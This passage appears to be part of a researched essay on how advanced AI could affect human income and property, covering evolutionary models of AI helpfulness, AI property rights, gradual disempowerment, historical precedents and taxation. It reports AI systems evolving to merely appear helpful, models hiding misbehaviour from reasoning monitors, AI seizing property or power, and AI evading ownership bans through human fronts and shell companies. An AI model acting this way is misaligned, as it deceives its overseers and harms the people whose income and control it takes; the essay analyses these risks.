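(2s − 1)p ÷ [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

which is about 0.53 if people target perfectly. If failures occur in only 2 per cent of cycles, people need about 86 per cent accuracy even without self-repair, and the limit on self-repair falls to about 0.20. More reliable AI would therefore have less reason to help, because it would need rescuing less often.

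These results assume that each system in a lineage acts independently, but copies of one model may all behave alike. A lineage whose systems all behave alike cannot spread its risk, so selection favours either full helpfulness or none. In the example without self-repair, this raises the accuracy people need from 74 to 88 per cent.

People can also reward helpful systems in normal cycles, with money, data or hardware. Selection favours full helpfulness if the reward is at least c/(2s − 1) of a system's normal output. At 95 per cent accuracy (s = 0.95), a reward of about 11 per cent is enough to cover a 10 per cent cost (c = 0.1). Customers ordinarily get good service in a similar way, and rewards work even if nothing ever fails. But people who had lost their wages and owned little capital would have less to offer.

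### How the arrangement can break down

Instead of helping people, a lineage could spend output on its own repair capacity, such as spare chips or robots that mend power lines. In the example with 95 per cent accuracy and no initial self-repair, each unit of output given up to help people brings nine units of extra repair after a failure. If a unit spent on self-repair brings more than nine units of repair, the favoured share of helpful behaviour drops straight from 45 per cent to zero.

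Growth alone can have the same effect if people can do only a fixed amount of repair. When the AI population doubles, each system gets half as much human help on average, while its ability to repair itself stays the same. If people target their help perfectly and the lineage starts with a hundredth of the human repair capacity, selection stops favouring helpfulness once the population has grown about 53-fold. That takes about six normal cycles if the population nearly doubles in each. If AI systems can keep growing without people, helpfulness eventually disappears permanently.

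People might also stop checking which systems helped them. Checking takes effort, but everyone benefits from more helpful AI, including those who never check. Lo and Zhao find that if everyone shares these benefits equally, people who check have fewer descendants than people who don't, and checking dies out. If those who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only once enough people do it. This part of the model is hard to apply to real institutions because it treats checking as an inherited human trait, whereas a company could dismiss its inspectors within a week, and a government could require the company to keep them.

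### Why some helpfulness may not be enough

Selection favours the amount of help that makes AI lineages grow fastest, which may be less than people need. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI activity raises the growth rate of the human population and self-directed activity lowers it. Both effects become stronger as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If the effects can grow without limit, the human population survives in the long run only if the helpful share is above

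harm ÷ (benefit + harm)

where benefit and harm are the effects of one unit of each kind of activity. If self-directed activity does half as much harm as helpful activity does good, at least a third of AI activity has to be helpful. The earlier example with 95 per cent accuracy and some self-repair produced only 24 per cent. AI systems would go on helping, yet the human population would eventually shrink towards zero, provided AI could outgrow it without human repairs. The decline might not show at first, because a small AI population has little effect on people. Laws that protected people from harm would lower the share of help they needed.

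Chance could also decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao simulated a world where a larger human population can do more repairs, which makes it more worthwhile for AI systems to help people. In 52 per cent of 1,000 runs from the same starting point, the AI systems' helpfulness reached the level needed for human survival within ten human generations. In one successful run, AI systems had five shared failures during the first generation, which slowed their growth and gave people time to expand their repair capacity. In a run with only one early failure, the human population declined.

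Humans are safer if AI cannot repair itself at all. As the human population falls, people can restore fewer AI systems after each failure, so the AI population also shrinks and does less harm. This keeps the human population from shrinking towards zero, but it may still suffer large losses. In one simulation, the human population fell until the AI population collapsed. The human population then recovered, and AI began to grow again.

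### The numbers nobody has measured

Lo and Zhao assume every important quantity in these calculations. They have no record of how often failures of the kind they describe occur, and no measurements of how much AI systems depend on human upkeep. To see how much the assumptions matter, they drew 400,000 random combinations from these ranges:

| Quantity | Assumed range |
|---|---|
| Chance of a shared failure per cycle | 0.1% to 5% |
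| Cost of helping, as a share of output | 2% to 50% |
| Chance that people restore a system they judge helpful | 50% to 100% |
| Chance that they misjudge a system | 0% to 30% |
| Helpful share needed for human survival | 10% to 90% |

With no self-repair and no rewards in normal cycles, only 2.4 per cent of the combinations produced enough help for human survival. A reward worth 20 per cent of normal output raised this to 36 per cent. When AI could do a tenth as much repair as people and there were no rewards, selection favoured no help at all in 95 per cent of the combinations. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen, so they are not chances of human survival. But they suggest that regular rewards for good service protect people much better than an offer of rescue after rare failures.

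### Machines that make more machines

Competition between firms might remove AI systems that work for themselves, since firms want machines that produce something they can sell. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) examines this in an economy where humans own all the firms and the fixed supply of electricity. Each machine lasts for one period. Its software sets aside some of the machine's output for new machines that run the same software and turns the rest into goods for people. The firm that uses the machine decides only how much electricity to give it.

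For illustration, suppose that N units of machines sharing all the electricity produce 4N/(N + 1) units of output:

| Machines | Output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 0 |

People do best with one unit of machines, each of which makes one copy of itself. Suppose a software error creates a few machines that make 1.01 copies each. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium *evolutionarily stable* if such variants, initially too rare to affect prices, never outgrow the standard machines.

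If buyers know exactly what each machine's software does, prices can keep the variant from spreading. In the example, a standard machine uses electricity worth 1 and makes goods worth 1. The variant makes goods worth only 0.99. If buyers pay nothing for the variant's copies, the firm that owns it loses money by running it, so the firm switches it off.

If buyers cannot tell the machines apart, copies of the variant sell for the same price and receive the same electricity. The variant then grows 1 per cent faster each period. Eventually there are three units of machines. Output has risen by half, but the machines use all of it to replace themselves, so people receive nothing.

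Ely and Szentes's main result concerns the case where buyers see an imperfect measurement of how many copies a machine made. Suppose the measurement can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, and large errors are less likely than small ones. A variant that makes 1.05 copies gives a suspicious reading 12.5 per cent of the time. If firms destroy all its copies whenever that happens, only 1.05 × 0.875 ≈ 0.92 copies survive on average, and the variant dies out. A variant that makes 1.01 copies gives a suspicious reading only 0.5 per cent of the time, so about 1.005 copies survive on average and it spreads.

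In the model, some small deviation can always spread this way unless the measurements are perfect. The only stable outcome is that machines produce only more machines.

The result depends on extreme measurement errors being very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the variant that makes 1.01 copies would give a suspicious reading 5 per cent of the time, so it would leave about 0.96 copies and die out. The buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single measurement of its maker. Real buyers could compare thousands of machines from the same lineage, which would make an average excess of 1 per cent easier to detect. People who were receiving nothing would also have good reason to switch off all the machines and start again, but the model includes no government or other way for them to act together.

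### What the two models imply for human income

Ely and Szentes reach a bleaker conclusion about ownership than Korinek. In Korinek's model, humans who own all the land can live on rent even when their wages are close to zero. In Ely and Szentes's stable outcome, humans own all the electricity, but its price has fallen to zero because firms have no goods to sell and so cannot pay for it. Humans hold all the wealth but have no income and consume nothing. As in the model by Catalini and colleagues, the machines own nothing but use up output that would otherwise have gone to people.

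Lo and Zhao's model contains no wages, prices or property, so it predicts only whether the human population would grow or decline, not whether people would be rich or poor. Income matters indirectly, because people need resources to repair and reward the AI systems that help them. If AI made people poorer, they could do less of both, and the systems' helpfulness would weaken further.

The models also differ in how accurately people have to judge AI systems. Lo and Zhao find that people can make some mistakes and still encourage AI systems to help, because each system either helps or doesn't, and helping brings a substantial advantage after a failure. In Ely and Szentes's model, a machine can shift an arbitrarily small part of its output towards copying, which is much harder to detect.

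### What companies select for today

Neither model closely describes today's AI industry. Companies decide which systems to train, release and retire, and a factory that makes computers does not normally install its own AI on them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also assumes that people will at first decide which systems receive computing power. It adds that once AI systems design their successors, later systems will depend on both human decisions and what earlier systems choose to build.

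*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selecting AI systems for usefulness makes them submissive, and that flattery is a greater danger than domination. A chatbot that agrees with everything its users believe may be popular even if it makes their unrealistic beliefs more extreme. So even if humans control which AI systems are selected, those systems may not do what is good for people.

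Stricter control can make the problem worse by favouring AI systems that only appear helpful. Lo and Zhao consider a regulator that penalises any AI system it judges unhelpful by limiting its copying, but is wrong 10 per cent of the time. In their example, being helpful reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, appearing helpful reduces it by 15 per cent, and escaping the regulator's control reduces it by 20 per cent. Helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's copies. Openly self-directed systems grow fastest if the penalty is weaker, and systems that only appear helpful overtake helpful ones if it is stronger, because mistaken penalties then remove too many of the helpful systems' copies.

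There is some evidence that AI systems learn to satisfy a test instead of its purpose. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. The study covered the training of particular models, so it does not show that deceptive lineages are displacing honest ones. But a company that keeps the models with the best test scores could unintentionally spread such behaviour.

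If people stopped controlling which systems multiply, helpfulness might fade slowly. In three simulations with 50 AI cycles per human generation, average helpfulness stayed at 87 per cent or more during the first human generation after controls ended, although the long-run levels were 48, 38 and 20 per cent. The population typically took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to come close to those levels. That would take 300 to 1,100 years at two cycles a year, but about 12 to 42 years if AI systems produced a new generation every week.

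## Whether human property would be respected

In the earlier model of land and machines, humans could live on the rent from about 2 per cent of the land while AI systems owned nearly everything else. That result assumes nobody takes this land from them. A deed or a share certificate brings in income only because courts and police enforce it and other owners respect it. Today people staff the courts and the police, and taxes on people's work help to pay for them. If machines did all this work, human owners would rely on AI systems, or on the few people who controlled them, to honour claims that most owners could not enforce on their own.

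### Why AI systems might want the same law

Robin Hanson compares people in a world of far more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, he writes in *Prefer Law to Values*, so they need the inhabitants to be law-abiding enough to leave their savings alone much more than they need them to share their values. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on what they own if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to people. He adds in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings today could keep many descendants alive if property stayed secure, though richer neighbours might outbid them for scarce things such as sea views.

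AI systems that own property would need some kind of law if they had disputes with one another. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes a social contract between humans and AI systems, argues that AI systems would value the contract as protection against each other as well as against people. Taking property from one class of owner, such as humans, might then make other owners fear for their own.

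Suppose humans own 2 per cent of all wealth and AI systems own 98 per cent. Seizing the human share would make the AI systems about 2 per cent richer. But suppose it also led each of them to expect a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of losing everything in the same way. If they discount future income at 5 per cent a year, that risk would make their property worth about 2 per cent less to them, cancelling the gain. If humans still owned half of all wealth, the yearly risk would have to be about fifty times greater to cancel the gain. On this reasoning, human property is in most danger when people still own a great deal but can no longer defend it.

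Seizing human property would frighten AI systems that own property only if they thought they could be next. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects in *Dos Capital* that AI systems will cooperate in taking human property while respecting one another's, as stronger groups have often done to people who were rich but powerless. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) quotes a historian's account of such a case. The Portuguese Inquisition, which lasted from 1536 to 1821, singled out rich merchants of Jewish descent, made its victims surrender all their assets and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they could not recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. The seizures continued even though they frightened other owners, because the Inquisition kept the money while the country's traders bore the cost.

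AI systems that own capital might have more reason to protect people's property if they expected newer systems to overtake them. Even the most capable system could soon fall as far behind its successors as people were behind it, and it would then benefit from a rule protecting owners who can no longer compete. This reason would be weaker if AI systems could upgrade themselves or agree on a rule that protected older systems but not people.

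The abstract of *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 lecture at the University of Oxford, raises a deeper doubt about Hanson's argument. People value the rule of law partly because they have limited memories, play favourites and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limits have less reason to value it. For example, a human government that seizes one group's land cannot easily prove that it will stop there. AI systems that could inspect one another's plans might be able to prove that they would stop, so other owners would not need to fear for their own property.

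### What trade can protect

Salib and Goldstein rely on trade instead of fear. They begin with a world in which AI systems have no rights, and a company may switch off or retrain any system whose goals differ from its own. A system that could resist would have good reason to. They describe the conflict with illustrative payoffs, which are the same for both sides:

| | The other side attacks | The other side keeps the peace |
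|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Keep the peace | 0 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had kept the peace. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

A legal right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. Suppose humans could still make AI systems work for them but had to treat them better. The systems would obey only if they got more than 1,000, and humans would keep to the arrangement only if they got more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the systems alone. The arrangement can therefore satisfy both sides only if it is worth more than 4,000 in total. Humans would also lose whatever the right gave to AI systems, so the systems would doubt that humans intended to keep honouring it.

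Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI system could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and a court could enforce the deal. In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack.

They leave out discounting and suggest that it would only increase the number of exchanges needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If a party values each exchange 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3,000 to it, which is less than it would gain by attacking. For trade to be worth more, the discount must stay below 0.06 per cent per exchange. That is about 20 per cent a year with one exchange a day, but only about 3 per cent with one a week.

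Both sides must also trust each other. Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side does best to attack if it knows the other will attack, and to keep the peace otherwise. If peace is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should keep the peace only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is below 50 per cent. Salib and Goldstein think granting AI systems rights could signal peaceful intentions and so help both sides choose to cooperate.

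The argument draws on evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the reverse. But in nearly all such cases, both sides could produce something the other wanted.

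Human owners might not be able to rely on trade to protect their property. Someone who robs the technician who repairs his servers risks losing the repairs, but a field he seizes goes on producing without its former owner. Trade therefore gives the least protection to rent and returns on capital, which people would live on after full automation.

*Might Law Save Us from Uncaring AI*, a forum essay about Hanson's claim, says that, at first sight, a stronger party would take property whenever its value, minus the cost of taking it, exceeded what the owner could produce with it. The field in the earlier example was worth $60,000 to an AI system and $20,000 to a human farmer. If the AI system valued the farmer's produce at the full $20,000, it would gain from taking the field at any cost below $40,000. If it had no use for the produce, the limit would rise to $60,000. The essay's author had assumed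 that law could not restrain AI far more capable than people, but later partly changed their mind.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once humans have nothing to offer. AI systems could buy land and minerals from people, but that would give them a reason for peace only until they had bought what they wanted. After that, peace would depend on human work staying valuable. This could happen if AI systems were short of chips, which people do not need to survive, but not if they were short of energy, which people do need. In an energy shortage, an AI system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

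Property rights for AI also have drawbacks. They would let AI systems accumulate the means to attack, and Mowshowitz thinks AI systems that could own capital would end up with all of it even if they respected what humans owned. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems any right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities fully private. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) considers the worry that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. It proposes balancing AI rights against human rights through due process, as courts do when human rights conflict.

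### How strong the AI systems would have to be

Even a party that expects to win a war may prefer peace, because war destroys some of what it wants to win. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40 per cent on average from fighting, so both would gain from any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 per cent.

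The same reasoning gives the largest share that humans could keep when the sides are unequal. If AI systems would win with probability p, and war would destroy a fraction d of all resources, they can expect p(1 − d) from fighting and will accept peace only if it gives them at least as much. Humans can keep at most

1 − p(1 − d)

| Chance that AI systems win | Resources destroyed | Largest share humans can keep |
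|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 28% |
| 99% | 20% | 21% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

A small share could still be plenty. In the earlier example where total income grew from 100 to 10,000, 2 per cent would be 200, more than three times the 60 that humans started with. Humans could also make war more destructive. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AI after a takeover, like the one Russia built to launch its nuclear weapons if its leaders died.

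But the calculation assumes that both sides know the odds and that the bargain lasts. If AI systems keep getting stronger, they can demand a larger share every year. Humans who foresee this have a reason to attack while they still can, and AI systems have a reason to expect an attack. Salib and Goldstein call this a *Thucydides Trap*, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. They think the gains from trade would outweigh this danger, but those gains again depend on humans having something to trade.

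Matthew Barnett's defence of property rights for AI fits the upper rows of the table. People can deter an AI system with limited power because it could lose what it owns by breaking the law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote a book with Nate Soares arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, is concerned with the last row. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he objects that economists treat human property rights as if they were laws of physics, and compares relying on those rights to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea.

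Barnett and Yudkowsky can therefore both be right, about different AI systems. A single system that could defeat every human and machine opponent without loss to itself would have no reason to obey a court. A thousand systems of similar strength would each have to consider what the others would do. Nobody knows which is more likely, and a world could move from the second situation towards the first if a few systems became much stronger than the rest.

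Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, makes a related objection to Trammell and Patel's forecast of extreme inequality among human owners. He finds it odd that AI could become so capable yet remain under human control and 2025 property law. He considers a loss of control more realistic. If AI does bring abundance while remaining under human control, he expects people's understanding of property to change considerably. Mowshowitz agrees, and points out that Trammell and Patel's own remedy, a heavy wealth tax, is a mild way of not respecting private property.

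Thompson's objection does not show that human owners would lose everything. Companies and governments already respect the property of people who are far less powerful than they are. But these institutions consist of people, who want their own homes and savings to be safe.

### When governments stop needing their people

Human property could also become less secure without any rebellion. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments serve their people partly because they depend on them to pay taxes, fight in armies and staff government offices. A government that wants skilled workers has to educate them, and even a dictator needs police willing to follow his orders.

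AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens. If machines did most of the work, a government could get its revenue by taxing the machines' owners. With automated weapons, it would not need soldiers willing to fire on a crowd, and it could use automated surveillance to stop protests before they grew. AI systems might also draft laws too complicated for people to use in their own defence. Elections could continue, but politicians would lose less by ignoring the result.

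Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, which roughly match a falling human share and a falling human level. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay wealthy but lose their influence over the economy and the state. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Relative disempowerment could lead to the absolute kind, because people without influence would find it harder to stop a later government from cutting their income or taking their property. Payments from the state would not remove this danger, because people would depend on the government for income after losing their leverage over it.

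Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which a small human elite controls the machines. Owners of capital have historically needed workers and soldiers. Without that need, he argues, an elite would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a basic income. Small property owners would also be vulnerable, since they could neither strike nor fight.

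States that rely on oil revenue show part of this process. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these *rentier states* depend less on taxing their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But citizens who lost political leverage have not always lost income. Kuwait and Qatar have paid their citizens generously from oil and gas revenue while giving them limited political power. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. Oil states still need people to work and to serve in their armies, so they do not show what a government would do if it needed nobody.

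Pensioners are another partial exception. Most do no paid work and few could fight, yet governments in rich democracies protect their property and often increase their pensions. Pensioners vote, and younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Family ties and elections can protect people who are no longer useful, as long as those who can still use force keep respecting election results. Hanson's comparison with retirement is less comforting because robots would have no human parents and would never become old people.

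### Owners who lost their role

Several groups of owners have lost the military or economic role that once supported their position, or faced rivals who were much stronger. Their property met very different fates:

| Owners | What happened |
|---|---|
| Samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors | The government introduced conscription in 1873 and turned the samurai's stipends into bonds in 1876 |
| British landed aristocracy | Farm rents fell from the 1870s; the top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 80 per cent in 1949 |
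| Russian landowners | The new Soviet government abolished private landownership without compensation in 1917 |
| Japanese landlords | From 1946 the government bought most rented farmland at fixed prices, which inflation soon made almost worthless |
| The Cherokee, in the south-eastern United States | The army forced them off their land in 1838, despite treaties and a Supreme Court ruling in their favour |

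The British aristocracy is the best historical example in support of Hanson's view. Factory owners grew richer than most landowners, but they relied on the same courts and property law. Many bought estates or married into landed families, so an attack on landowners' property would have threatened their own. Landowners with coal, urban land or railway shares did well, and the Duke of Westminster's family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London. Others sold their estates as rents fell and taxes rose. The comparison with AI owners is weak because human newcomers could join the landed class and aristocrats who lost their estates could take jobs.

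Carvalho uses the samurai to illustrate how technology can destroy a class's position. Conscripted peasants with modern rifles could beat highly skilled swordsmen, and the conscript army defeated the samurai who rebelled in 1877. By then most samurai had exchanged their stipends for bonds that paid a fixed income, and many received less than before. The price of rice roughly doubled over the next few years, which cut the value of that income further. The stipends were promises by the state, so their loss is a closer precedent for pensions and basic income than for land or shares. Many former samurai found work as officials, officers and teachers, but full automation would eliminate such jobs for people.

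Japan's landlords resembled the humans of Korinek's model more closely, because many lived on rent from land that others farmed. They lost most of that land after a military defeat, under foreign occupiers who wanted to break their power. In Russia, peasants had already begun seizing estates before the government made it legal. In both countries the people who worked the land could use it without the owner, as AI systems could.

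The Cherokee case supports Mowshowitz. The Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper in their own language. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory, but Georgia gave their land to white settlers by lottery that same year. A common estimate is that about 4,000 Cherokee died during the removal that followed. The settlers kept careful records of who owned each plot and expected the courts to uphold them. They did not fear for their own property because the law clearly distinguished them from the people they displaced.

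Carvalho considers the treatment of indigenous peoples under colonialism the closest precedent for his worst case. The settlers, though, wanted the farmland the Cherokee lived on, while AI systems might mostly want things that people can spare. The Cherokee also never controlled the American government, whereas people run every government today and could write protections before AI becomes powerful. But Georgia's example shows that such protections do little if those with the power to enforce them choose not to.

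A society can also decide that something should never have been property. In 1833, Britain passed a law to abolish slavery in most of its empire and paid the slave owners £20 million. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 and paid owners almost nothing. If most human wealth consisted of AI systems, and the law came to treat those systems as persons, human owners could lose that wealth just as suddenly. People who thought the systems could suffer might consider the loss just, but the former owners would still need another income.

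### Losing wealth without a seizure

An owner can keep every legal right to a property and still lose most of its value. Inflation does this to anyone whose income is fixed in money. A German with 100,000 marks of government bonds in 1913 was well off, but by November 1923 that sum would not buy a loaf of bread. People who owned houses or factories still had them. France's inflation was milder, yet by 1928 the franc had lost four fifths of its pre-war value in gold. If prices rise by 7 per cent a year, a person living on $20,000 a year from fixed-interest bonds loses half their purchasing power in about ten years.

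Taxes on wealth raise the amount a person needs for the self-support condition. With constant living costs and a yearly tax t on all wealth, the condition becomes

W ≥ s/(r − t)

Someone who lives on investment returns and spends $20,000 a year needs $400,000 at a 5 per cent return, or about $667,000 if wealth is taxed at 2 per cent a year. At a 20 per cent return, the same tax raises the requirement only from $100,000 to about $111,000. Exempting small fortunes would spare these owners, but AI systems or very rich people might by then have more influence over tax law than small owners do.

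Shareholders can lose money through *dilution*, in which a company issues new shares and each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company. Suppose a company is worth $40 million and has 100,000 shares, of which a saver owns 1,000, worth $400,000. If the company sells another 100,000 shares at the full price of $400 each, it receives $40 million. The saver's share falls from 1 per cent to half a per cent, but his holding is still worth $400,000. If the company instead sells the new shares for $1 each to a business that its managers control, his holding falls to about $200,500. Company law often lets shareholders challenge such a sale, but they have to notice it and win in court.

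Fraud is harder to resist when the owner understands less than the person managing the property. The Osage Nation in Oklahoma owned the rights to the oil under its land and received more than $30 million from them in 1923. A 1921 federal law had placed many Osage under guardians, usually local white businessmen or lawyers, who controlled their spending. Many guardians stole from them, and some white residents murdered Osage people to inherit their shares of the oil income. In 1925 Congress restricted who could inherit those shares. The Osage still own the oil rights.

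People who relied on AI systems to manage their investments would face a similar gap in knowledge, even if they could choose the manager. Even small thefts could do damage. A client with $400,000 invested at 5 per cent would earn $20,000 a year. If the manager stole 1 per cent of the client's wealth each year, $16,000 of those earnings would be left in the first year. A client who didn't notice and kept spending $20,000 a year would run out of money after about 41 years.

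## Policies for keeping a human income

Paying every person enough to live on would take a large part of today's output, but might take only a small part of the output of a fully automated economy. The United States has about 340 million people and produces roughly $30 trillion a year. Giving each person $20,000 a year would cost $6.8 trillion, or 23 per cent of output. That is nearly all of the country's tax revenue, which Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, put at about 25 per cent of output.

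The share falls as output grows and rises with the cost of living:

| Output, compared with today | Living costs unchanged | Living costs double | Living costs rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 23% | 45% | More than all output |
| Twice as large | 11% | 23% | More than all output |
| Ten times as large | 2.3% | 4.5% | 23% |
| A hundred times as large | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.3% |

A payment that covers people's living costs is hardest to afford at the start, before the economy has grown. If output grew by 4.6 per cent a year, the median rate in RAND's simulation of an economy with AI agents, the payment would still take about 9 per cent of output after 20 years, even if living costs had not risen. The government must also be able to collect the money, which depends on who owns the machines and where they are.

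### Barring AI systems from owning property

A ban on AI ownership, like the American state laws described earlier, is meant to keep all returns and rents in human hands. If it worked, market selection could not move wealth to AI systems, however patient they were. A ban is easy to enact, but it would also rule out the possible benefits of AI property, such as assets that an injured person could claim in court.

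AI systems could evade a ban on owning capital by using human fronts. Suppose an AI system earns $1 million by trading and keeps the money in the account of a man it pays $20,000 a year. The bank's records show an ordinary investor. The AI system risks losing the money because the man could keep it, and no court would make him give it back. But an AI system that split its money evenly among 50 such people would lose only 2 per cent of it if one of them cheated.

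Shell companies are another way around the ban. A company in one country can belong to a second company in another, and the chain can end in a country whose law lets an AI system run a business without a human owner. Governments could require every company to name a person entitled to take its profits, but they would also have to check that this person could actually take them, which is much harder than checking a name.

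A ban on AI systems owning property might leave humans with less than a tax would if people and AI systems could easily evade the ban, because hidden property is difficult to tax. A government that allowed AI systems to own property openly could at least see how much they had.

Even a perfect ban on AI ownership would not give an income to people who own nothing, or stop AI systems from using up output they don't own.

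### Limiting the number of copies

Governments could instead limit the number of AI workers. Growiec and colleagues discuss a 2026 proposal called Plan A, by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Countries would agree to confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the total production of robots and computing hardware. Companies would bid for tradable permits to build within the cap. Governments would pay out the proceeds in equal shares as a "Citizen's Dividend".

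In the earlier example of copying, which had no cap, companies added AI workers until there were 123 million workers in all, and the wage of the million humans fell to $7,300. The example assumes that 60 per cent of output goes to workers, human and AI, and 40 per cent to the owners of buildings and equipment. If the government capped the total at 10 million workers, one more worker would earn $19,900, so companies would pay up to $12,600 a year for each permit to add an AI worker.

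| | No cap | Cap of 10 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human wage | $7,300 | $19,900 |
| Permit income per person | 0 | $113,400 |
| Income of owners of buildings and equipment | $598 billion | $133 billion |
| Output left after the cost of running AI | $605 billion | $266 billion |

Under a cap on copying AI systems, people who live on wages gain a great deal, but the economy produces less than half of what it could have. A tax would do better if the government could collect it. Without a cap, taxing a quarter of the owners' income would give each worker about $150,000 on top of the $7,300 wage, and the owners would still keep more than three times as much as under the cap. A cap therefore makes most sense where owners can avoid taxes, or where people have other reasons to slow the copying, such as scarce energy or the need to check what AI systems do.

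Growiec and colleagues consider permits equivalent to a tax on machines combined with a basic income. They think permits would be harder to evade than a tax, because a company has to buy the permit before it builds anything.

A cap in one country would push data centres abroad, and their owners could sell AI work back over the internet. A cap therefore needs agreement between states, and every state has a reason to cheat. In the example, each copy made outside the cap brings its owner $12,600 a year. A country that left the agreement could also gain industry and military power, while those that stayed lost both.

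Hardware is easier to count than software because few companies make the most advanced chips. But the number of AI workers each chip can run depends on the software. If better software doubled that number, the government would have to halve the number of chips to keep the same limit on AI workers.

### Which taxes would still raise money

Taxes on wages will raise less as machines replace workers. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that such a tax could raise, as a fraction of output:

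(1 − α) ÷ [1 + ε(1 − α)]

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much less people work when the tax reduces their pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 49 per cent of output when capital receives 35 per cent of income, 10 per cent when it receives 90 per cent, and 1 per cent when it receives 99 per cent.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption, as long as humans still do most of the consuming. A permanent 25 per cent tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages and existing wealth, because under either one $100 buys only $80 of goods at pre-tax prices. A consumption tax does not discourage saving, since people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. Replacing all existing American taxes would require a rate of about 37.5 per cent. Poor people spend more of their income than rich people do, so the tax takes a larger share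 of their income, but distributing the revenue equally can more than make up for this.

A consumption tax raises little if owners reinvest nearly all their income. At a rate of 25 per cent, someone with an income of $1 billion who spends $10 million of it, tax included, would pay $2 million, or 0.2 per cent of their income. An AI system that spent its income on chips to run more copies of itself would normally pay nothing, because consumption taxes exempt business investment.

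Taxing capital applies to this income but slows growth. In the earlier AK economy, capital earned 20 per cent a year and its owners reinvested half, so output grew by 10 per cent a year. Suppose the government takes a quarter of that income for people to spend, and the owners reinvest half of what is left. Growth falls to 7.5 per cent, and after 50 years output is 37 times its starting level instead of 117 times. Trammell and Patel explain that a similar tax would do less lasting damage in today's economy, because growth depends mainly on labour-saving technology. Even in an AK economy, though, people without capital would prefer a quarter of the smaller output to nothing.

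Owners can also move their capital. Suppose an investor has $100 in each of two countries, and one raises its tax. If he reinvests all his income in the other, he will have $200 there after about eight years at a 5 per cent return, but after little more than two years at 20 per cent. Trammell and Patel add that factories without workers can be built almost anywhere, including in international waters and perhaps in space. They think a capital tax would need strong international coordination. A tax haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

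They suggest taxing large inheritances especially heavily. People seem to care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they will spend themselves, so an inheritance tax should reduce saving by less than a tax on the living would.

### When AI systems own the capital

Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy in which an AI system owns all the capital and people live entirely on what the government collects by taxing it. They compare the tax to harvesting from a growing tree, because a higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow.

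In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly tax rate on an AI system's capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, whatever the system's goals. That rate is commonly estimated at about 4 per cent. Suppose $100 of capital grows to $120 in a year, after the AI system's own spending. The government takes 4 per cent of the $120, or $4.80, and leaves $115.20.

The best tax rate rises to about 11 per cent if people are less willing to accept a low income now for a higher one later. They then receive about $12.70 in the first year instead of $4.80, but the capital grows by only 7 per cent a year instead of 15. After about 14 years, they receive less than they would under the lower tax.

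The model assumes that the AI system pays its taxes, but a government that depended on AI systems for its police, courts and tax collection might be unable to enforce payment. The model also assumes that taxes do not change the fraction of its resources that the AI system invests, and it gives no weight to the AI system's own welfare.

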